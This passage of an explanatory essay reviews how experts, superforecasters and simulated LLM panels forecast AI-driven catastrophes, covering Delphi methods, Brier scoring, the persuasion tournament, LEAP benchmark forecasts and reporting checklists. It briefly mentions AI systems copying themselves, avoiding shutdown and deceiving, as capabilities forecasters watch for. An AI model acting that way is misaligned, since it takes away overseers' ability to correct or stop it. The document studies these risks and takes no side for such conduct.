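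The model and the direct estimates support the same conclusion, but each only weakly confirms the other. Many of the same people supplied both the model's inputs and the direct estimates, after reading the same 16-page briefing by Halstead and Righetti, and some had commented on earlier drafts of the report. The researchers chose the risk model's damage figure themselves, so the survey couldn't reveal disagreement about it. Halstead and Righetti list as a limitation that respondents could not discuss or revise their answers, and they describe the results as a guide to orders of magnitude.

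The disagreements may be more useful than the totals. Respondents differed sharply about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level criminal groups already are. The median respondent thought the risk would fall if companies kept models private with safeguards, or gave defenders a four-month head start before publication, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be long enough.

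The median expert expected the new capability to arrive in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because AI systems, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos, became much better at making exploits in 2026. The rest of the exercise is unaffected, because respondents estimated the damage assuming the capability already existed.

### Many small questions or one large one

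A panel can also estimate the total risk without a risk model. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities.

A direct estimate is quick to collect, and it lets panellists consider anything they think important, including how defenders and governments would react. But readers can't see what each panellist considered. One may have imagined a lone hobbyist and another a hostile state.

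Smaller questions make the reasoning visible and are often easier to answer. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking a problem down sometimes improves accuracy, but they also warn against breaking it down too far. A model with more parameters has more room for related errors and gives researchers more choices that outsiders will struggle to check. Simple models also tend to forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce. This counts against SaferAI's use of ten parameters, most with little data behind them, to model one ransomware scenario.

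Agreement on each step of a model can also be misleading, because panellists may still disagree about the total. Their dispute must then be about how the steps fit together, which the organisers settled when they chose the model. The simplest safeguard is to ask the panel for a direct estimate of the total before showing them the model's result. If the model gives $50 million and the panel expects $500 million, either the model omits something or the panellists' separate answers don't match their overall view. Either is worth investigating before anyone publishes a number.

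### Can language models stand in for panellists?

A full set of risk models needs thousands of estimates, more than nine volunteers can supply, so Murray and colleagues created five simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional backgrounds. They tested the simulated panel on the one scenario that humans had also estimated. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human figures on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70 per cent.

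Because the model multiplies its inputs, those gaps multiply too. If the simulated panel put both the number of attackers and the number of attempts 70 per cent below the human figures, its total would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of the human total. In the study, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

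The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, which could reflect a lack of variety more than good evidence. They sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, though the instructions said that an AI system able to solve the harder task could also solve the easier ones. Murray and colleagues offer several explanations, including that they may have ranked the tasks incorrectly.

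Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more widely, and a revised version of their paper covers three cybersecurity benchmarks. The correlations between the panels' estimates and AI agents' real success rates are now 0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 in the February 2026 version. When the researchers hid one success rate and had the simulated panel estimate it from the others, the typical error was about 5 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

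They then repeated the test without the names of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two, and most of it came back once the panel knew which agents it was judging. The simulated experts were therefore relying mainly on what they had learned about the relative strength of different AI systems. That is real knowledge, but its subject is heavily documented, unlike criminals' plans.

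These tests also used a single round of answers, so they are evidence about simulated experts, not the Delphi procedure. The evidence on later rounds is less encouraging. In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the SaferAI ransomware study, five personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback. When the same persona ran on different models, the gap only narrowed from 4.8 points to 4.4, so a panel of five personas on one model is closer to one expert than to five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the differences between models. The ranges that simulated experts give are also unreliable, since they contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

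The rerun also partly explained the low quantity estimates. The briefing listed a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6 per cent of the human median at every level of capability. Repeating the exercise with a human panel would have meant recruiting nine busy people again. The strongest argument for simulated panels is probably that they are easy to rerun, which also lets organisers add new evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of melting ice sheets with observations made after the original, GPT-5.1's median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28 per cent.

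### Why a match is not proof

Accurate predictions of benchmark results do not show that a simulated panel can estimate other quantities in a risk model. Each benchmark task has a fixed setting and a clear definition of success, and researchers have published hundreds of similar results. None of this is true of the number of criminal groups that would take up ransomware because AI made it easier. That number depends on people's choices, and nobody has a list of past cases to learn from. The simulated panels did worst on this kind of question. Their answers were close to the human medians on probabilities and near-term estimates but further from them on open-ended counts and distant dates.

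A model's agreement with human experts does not show that its estimates are accurate, because the experts may be wrong. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the human experts in group A of SaferAI's pilot. Groups A and B were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from group B. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group. This evidence supports calling GPT-5.1 accurate only if group A was right.

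Human and language model panels can also make the same mistake, because language models learn from the reports that cybersecurity experts read and write, and SaferAI gave both panels the same baseline figures. If the true number of ransomware groups were five times the baseline, both panels would probably be far too low, and their agreement would make the error harder to notice. Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on benchmarks and a sensible response to new evidence as tests that a bad method would fail. They treat agreement with humans as supporting evidence, and accept that none of this is final proof.

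SaferAI's use of simulated experts went beyond its evidence. It compared them with human experts on one scenario, where they produced a much lower total, and then relied on them for eight others, including sabotage and espionage by states. A better use of a small budget would be to fill in the whole model with a simulated panel, find the two or three parameters that change the total most, and have human experts estimate those. In the ransomware scenario, those parameters would probably have been the quantities, which the simulated panel estimated least reliably.

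## Testing expert forecasts against events

The most direct way to check an estimate, whether it comes from a person or a language model, is to wait for the outcome and compare the two. For yes-or-no questions, researchers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

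- A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- A forecast of 0.5 for an event that happens scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.64. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. One good score may be luck, so organisers average the scores over many questions.

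Panellists get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a panellist thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance. If she reports a probability q, her expected score is 0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q². That is 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.5 and 0.30 if she reports 1.

The Brier score also reflects how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration does not measure. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a man who forecasts a 30 per cent chance every day is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. A woman in the same town forecasts 90 per cent on a quarter of the days and 10 per cent on the rest, and it rains exactly as often as she predicts. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her average Brier score is 0.09, better than his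 0.21.

### What anyone can score

Some forecasts can be checked against results that anyone can look up, such as a benchmark score, a company's revenue or the outcome of a laboratory trial. Others, such as whether AGI exists by a given date, need someone to judge the outcome. A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. LEAP, the institute's recurring survey, asks whether more than half of its own panellists will agree that it does. Questions worded this way can be answered, but the forecasts are then predictions of people's opinions.

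Forecasts of human extinction are almost as hard to score as ratings of what ought to happen, because no one could check them if extinction occurred.

Forecasts of rare disasters can be scored in principle, but the scores carry very little information. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a major man-made epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent. If ten years pass without an epidemic, an observer who initially thought both forecasts equally likely to be right should favour the lower one by only about 53 to 47.

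A set of forecasts is easier to test than a single one. The MIT panel's average estimates gave each of 18 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If those figures are right, the expected number of catastrophes is at least 1.8, and if the risks were independent, the chance of seeing none would be at most 15 per cent. Five years without a catastrophe would be evidence against the estimates, though not decisive, since the risks share causes and one event could count under several of them.

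Early tests of forecasts mostly cover short-range questions, because those resolve first. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes this point about ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of language models as forecasters. Only a fraction of its questions have resolved so far, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in how models compare with people, but the same limit applies to tests of human forecasters.

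### The persuasion tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that debates about extinction tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh clashing claims. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to address this. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 people, some experts on particular threats and the others superforecasters, to make forecasts, explain them and try to change one another's minds.

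The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the chance of human extinction at 6 per cent. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

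Because the outcomes would not be known for decades, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts. Participants who predicted the others well gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are right, because someone can predict a group's forecasts accurately and still share its mistakes.

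Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs because they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

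Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a team of mostly anonymous usernames, and another had wanted to set up calls. The panel was also unusual. Commenters noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meet-up, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Worry about extinction from AI is common in that movement.

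A follow-up project removed some of these problems. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, picked 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, referred by staff of the project's funder and by others in the effective altruism community. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

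The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their remaining disagreement.

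Both groups thought AI that beats people at almost all economically relevant thinking would probably exist by 2100 (90 per cent for the sceptics, 88 for the concerned). But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned. The two groups gave similar chances, 30 and 40 per cent respectively, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. Neither starting point can be checked against events by 2030.

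In this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes the permanent disempowerment that the AI Impacts survey counted.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how accurate the forecasts were. Four of the outcomes concerned AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

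| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If the Olympiad question is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84 (lower is better). An uninformed forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

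Over all 38 questions, however, experts answering in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The climate questions help explain the tie. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts forecast that machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air would remove 0.60 million tonnes that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. In these examples the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. A general habit of expecting rapid change would have been enough to produce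 the experts' better results on AI.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. This combined forecast may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

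As a simple precaution, organisers who ask about a quantity with historical data can publish the trend line next to the panel's answer and ask panellists whose forecasts depart from the trend to explain why.

### Biology: a test passed early and a trial that disappointed

The institute's study of biological risk, which gave the estimates of 0.3 and 1.5 per cent for a yearly epidemic risk, also asked its 46 experts and 22 generalists when AI would reach the capabilities in question. They mostly predicted dates that were too late. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, most expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, as measured by the Virology Capabilities Test, only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another of the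 capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast then applied, and their estimate for 2028 should have risen from 0.3 to about 1.5 per cent. But a panellist who expected a model to first pass the test in 2035 may have pictured a much more capable system. Learning that a 2025 model could pass might reasonably make her think that the test is a weaker indicator of danger than she had supposed.

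A later experiment gives some support to that idea. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came in, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the medians in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

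| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With 153 participants, those success rates mean that about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from language models. But four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true rate of roughly 1 to 13 per cent, so even the superforecasters' forecast of 16 per cent was probably too high.

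The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the samples were small and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. They mainly overestimated novices, predicting that nearly a third would succeed with the internet alone. They expected language models to add 10 percentage points, only slightly more than the superforecasters' 8. The virologists may have overestimated novices because people who have done a procedure for years can forget how hard it was to learn.

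Within about a year, forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on a biology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. The two errors are compatible if test questions leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. Group B made a similar argument in SaferAI's pilot on malware.

Sixty-five of the 77 answered again three months later, after they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a major man-made outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The estimates also moved closer together, but people had seen the evidence and the group's answers at the same time, so there is no way to tell which caused this.

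### LEAP in 2026

LEAP lets the institute compare forecasts with events every few months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panellists' forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence. Early results suggest that the panel has underestimated progress, at least on benchmarks.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists predicted the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* records that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, matching the median expert forecast for 2030.

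That slightly overstates the forecasting error. A reader pointed out under the post that the set contained only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each and three between them, so GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI systems could already solve collectively. Each problem is worth almost seven points, and the median forecast of 14 per cent meant about two problems. Some panellists had expected similar progress, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60 per cent by 2030.

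The panel's next forecast was tested sooner. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. A model's 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80 per cent horizon was an hour and a half. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A further 10 per cent increase by the end of the year would reach the experts' median forecast.

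Panellists seem to be adjusting their forecasts. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth waves raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040, on average, on a ten-level scale of how much technologies change society. The superforecasters' average rose more this time, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. The superforecasters also now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks at the 80 per cent level by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does.

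Other forecasters have predicted benchmark results more accurately. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people with an interest in AI, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
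|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

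The forecasters were close on some benchmarks and too high or too low on others. They may have come close because they expected rapid progress, which was the right outlook for 2025, or because they follow benchmarks closely and the organisers gave them recent scores to start from. Their much larger error on revenue shows how quickly accuracy falls on questions that aren't about benchmarks.

They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI interprets this as another case of forecasters underestimating uplift, and compares it to an earlier study, probably the institute's on biological risk. That interpretation is doubtful, because the rating is a company's judgement about its model, and the participants in the institute's study underestimated a test score.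 In the one trial discussed here that directly measured help to novices, forecasters overestimated that help.

### Does accuracy carry over to catastrophes?

Organisers could rely on the long-range estimates of people who forecast next year's events well if those people also agreed about the distant future. Performance weighting similarly assumes that skill on questions with known answers carries over to the questions that matter. The persuasion tournament partly tested this, and so far the skill hasn't carried over. When the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, the groups' views on long-term risks showed no consistent pattern, and the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero.

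The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial's results gave a median chance of 0.18 per cent for a major outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3 per cent for everyone. This is weak evidence of a small difference, because the group was small, ten of its members were superforecasters, and half of them gave answers between 0.01 and about 0.7 per cent. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to match humans by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as people who expected it later.

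Forecasting skill may still help with rare events, since thirty-eight questions, only a few of them about AI, may be too few to detect a weak link. The next batch from the tournament resolves in 2030. For now, a good record of forecasting benchmarks is no reason to prefer someone's estimate of extinction risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find questions that would narrow the gap between their two groups sooner. They looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about 2100. They give an example of how to measure one. A concerned participant starts at 25 per cent. She thinks a certain event has a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030, and that her estimate would fall to 6.2 per cent if it did and rise to 29.7 if it didn't. The two must average out to where she started:

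0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

She can expect her forecast to change, though not to rise or fall on average. The larger the change she expects, the better the crux.

The best crux that both groups shared was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent, which is less than the researchers had hoped. Economic effects and general progress in AI, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes, so following benchmarks until 2030 will probably not resolve disagreements about 2100.

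### Should these numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on these probabilities, though they don't object to people holding or discussing them. They distinguish three kinds of estimate. Inductive estimates rely on past cases, as when an insurer prices car insurance. Deductive estimates rely on a well-tested theory, such as the physics that predicts an asteroid's path. Extinction caused by AI has no suitable class of past cases and no such theory, which leaves subjective estimates. These express one person's judgement as a number, and the paper's subtitle calls this "pseudo-quantification".

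The institute's own results give them a good deal of support. Two groups that were equally accurate in their short-term forecasts differed by a factor of six in their estimates of extinction risk. Among the people chosen for the follow-up, the difference was more than a hundredfold, and eight weeks of argument hardly changed it. In a public survey that was part of the same tournament, showing respondents example odds cut their risk estimates almost a millionfold. The tournament didn't test whether experts and superforecasters are as easily swayed.

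One argument for forecasting unprecedented risks is that governments estimate them even when they write nothing down. A ministry that leaves a technology unregulated acts as if the risk were small enough to accept, and one that bans it acts as if the risk were large, but nobody else can examine the judgement behind either decision. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends using probabilities for rare and unprecedented events, including in policy. She argues that they complement scenario planning and make forecasters accountable, because anyone can track who turns out to be right about AI progress. Hickman worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus and co-authored the tournament paper, so she had a stake in the answer. Her point about accountability is strong for forecasts of benchmark results but weak for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to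 check them.

In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk turns out to be tiny. This is sensible, but it leaves out expensive measures that would be worth their cost only if the risk were substantial, and those are the ones people argue about.

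Ranges can help with that argument. A doctoral researcher in risk analysis, commenting on a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, proposed starting from the decision. A probability matters only if it lies on one side or the other of the threshold at which somebody would act differently. Suppose, with invented costs, that a rule on screening DNA orders would cost $1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The rule pays for itself if that chance is above 0.2 per cent:

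0.5 × 0.002 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, with a median of 0.3. The threshold falls inside that range, so the case for the rule depends on whose estimate the government believes. The government could decide without knowing who is right if the rule cost $10 million, because the threshold would drop to 0.002 per cent and everyone in the middle half would support it. The same is true at $25 billion, where the threshold would rise to 5 per cent and none of them would.

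Some sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project reasoned in the same way. One said that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. People whose estimates differ 25-fold may therefore agree about what to do, and an organiser who asks only for the probability won't learn that they agree.

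Conditional questions allow a partial test. The question "What is the chance of an epidemic in 2028 if AI matches the best virologists?" combines a capability, which researchers can measure, with a link from that capability to harm, which they mostly can't. The forecasts about the capability have already been checked against events. For the link to harm, Parry and colleagues asked people before the trial ended how different results would change their estimates of an outbreak, then asked again once they knew the result. Comparing the answers shows whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. A forecaster who keeps the same estimate whatever the trial finds isn't basing it on that kind of evidence. The comparison can't show whether an estimate of 0.2 per cent is more accurate than one of 0.3 per cent.

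## Reporting the result and reading it critically

Until readers can score a forecast of catastrophe against what happened, they can judge it only by the method used to produce it, and only if the organisers have documented that method.

### What organisers should disclose

Organisers should state how they defined an expert, how they found their panellists, how many people they invited and how many answered each round. They should publish the questions in full and describe what panellists saw between rounds. They should also report the consensus criterion and when they set it, the spread of the answers as well as the average, some information about the people who dropped out, and who funded the study.

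Health researchers have turned requirements like these into checklists. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo et al., 2024) lists 35 items for any study that uses a consensus method in health research. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano et al., 2024) presents DELPHISTAR, a list of 38 items for Delphi studies. Each team chose its items through its own three-round Delphi study. The table compares the main items with what the MIT organisers published.

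| Item | ACCORD | DELPHISTAR | MIT Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an expert | Listed | Listed | Published |
| Recruitment and invitations | Listed | Listed | Published, with response rates for two of four channels |
| Questions | Full questionnaire where possible | Description | Definitions, scales and severity rubric |
| Feedback between rounds | Listed | Listed | Described, with examples |
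| Consensus criterion | Definition and reasons | Definition and measurement | Conflicting versions |
| Results of each round | Final outcome only | Listed | Final results only |
| Funding | Source and funder's role | Source | Source and funder's role |
| Conflicts of interest | Organisers and panellists | Not listed | Organisers, with a general note on panellists |
| Public data | Not listed | Not listed | Available |

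The MIT organisers did fairly well by these standards, and on data they did more than either checklist requires, but their worst omission was the results of the first two rounds.

The gaps in DELPHISTAR are partly the result of close votes. An item was included if at least 75 per cent of panellists rated its importance 6 or 7 out of 7. An item on how organisers handle refusals and dropouts got 41 of 56 votes (73 per cent), one short of the threshold. Another, on panellists' competence and conflicts of interest, also got 73 per cent. Organisers can therefore follow the list exactly and still leave out two things that a reader of an AI risk study would badly want to know.

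The ACCORD panel shows why it matters when a consensus threshold is set. Gattrell and colleagues decided in advance that an item needed 80 per cent agreement in at least two rounds. An item on the role of patients and the public received 87.5, 73.1 and 76 per cent in successive rounds, so it failed. Had they chosen the threshold afterwards, they could have set it at 75 per cent and called the last result a consensus. Instead, the steering committee reported the failure and then restored the item by its own unanimous vote, so readers can see that it overruled the panel, even if they dislike the decision.

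Neither checklist was designed for AI governance. Gattrell and colleagues didn't intend ACCORD for fields outside health, though a later guide, *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, suggests it may help in related fields such as the social sciences. DELPHISTAR covers the social sciences, but 87 per cent of its first-round panel worked in health. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, no reporting guideline for Delphi studies is widely adopted yet.

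The checklists also give little guidance on reporting probabilities. Under ACCORD, organisers may report means, medians or ranges, so a study that publishes only mean probabilities complies, even when the median is a third of the mean. Organisers of an AI risk study could use DELPHISTAR and add the median, the range of the middle half of the estimates, a summary of panellists' interests and the data. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends naming panellists who consent. The MIT organisers named most of their panellists by listing them as co-authors.

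### What the MIT panel estimated

Panellists rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
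|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems have abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems. The order within the five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. False information is among the 18 risks at or above 10 per cent, but its interval extends below that threshold, so a slightly different group of raters could have reduced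 the headline count to 17.

Mitigations lowered the mean severity rating of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Panellists still gave every risk at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10 per cent: three of those in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they accept that panellists may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work. The fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities therefore reflects optimism about mitigation in general, and a regulator can't credit it to any particular measure, such as audits or licensing.

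The study's other main finding is a split between who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them. For nearly all the risks, panellists gave AI users and people affected by AI systems a median vulnerability of 4 or 5 out of 5. For responsibility, people affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, while developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it got 4 or 5. Panellists rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicine have the same split, with passengers and patients bearing the harm that manufacturers and regulators have to prevent, but that those industries have enforced standards and liability rules to make up for it.

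This finding doesn't depend on anyone's ability to estimate small probabilities, so it is easier to trust. Its weakness is that each responsibility rating combined three things: whether an actor ought to address the risk, whether it can, and whether it contributes to the harm. A government that ought to act but lacks the skill could get the same rating of 3 as a company with the skill but no obligation. Panellists also interpreted "vulnerable" differently. One objected that users suffer the effects of attacks on AI systems, but the systems' developers and deployers are the ones exposed to attack.

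### What counts as a catastrophe

The outcomes that counted as "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a power failure across several countries, the global collapse of democracy and a worldwide loss of privacy. Readers will probably take the word to mean only mass death. Each panellist gave one set of probabilities per scenario, covering all ten areas of harm together, so nobody can work out how much of the 12.8 per cent for false information is about deaths and how much is about financial losses.

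The financial threshold is the lowest. The organisers first set it at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot, because some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. Some panellists seem to have added up losses over the five years. One, commenting on false information, referred to a "catastrophic $20B level", which is presumably $100 billion divided by five. The same panellist put scams in Australia alone at around $10 billion a year and doubted that anyone could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over the period. A comment on discrimination also uses $20 billion a year as a benchmark.

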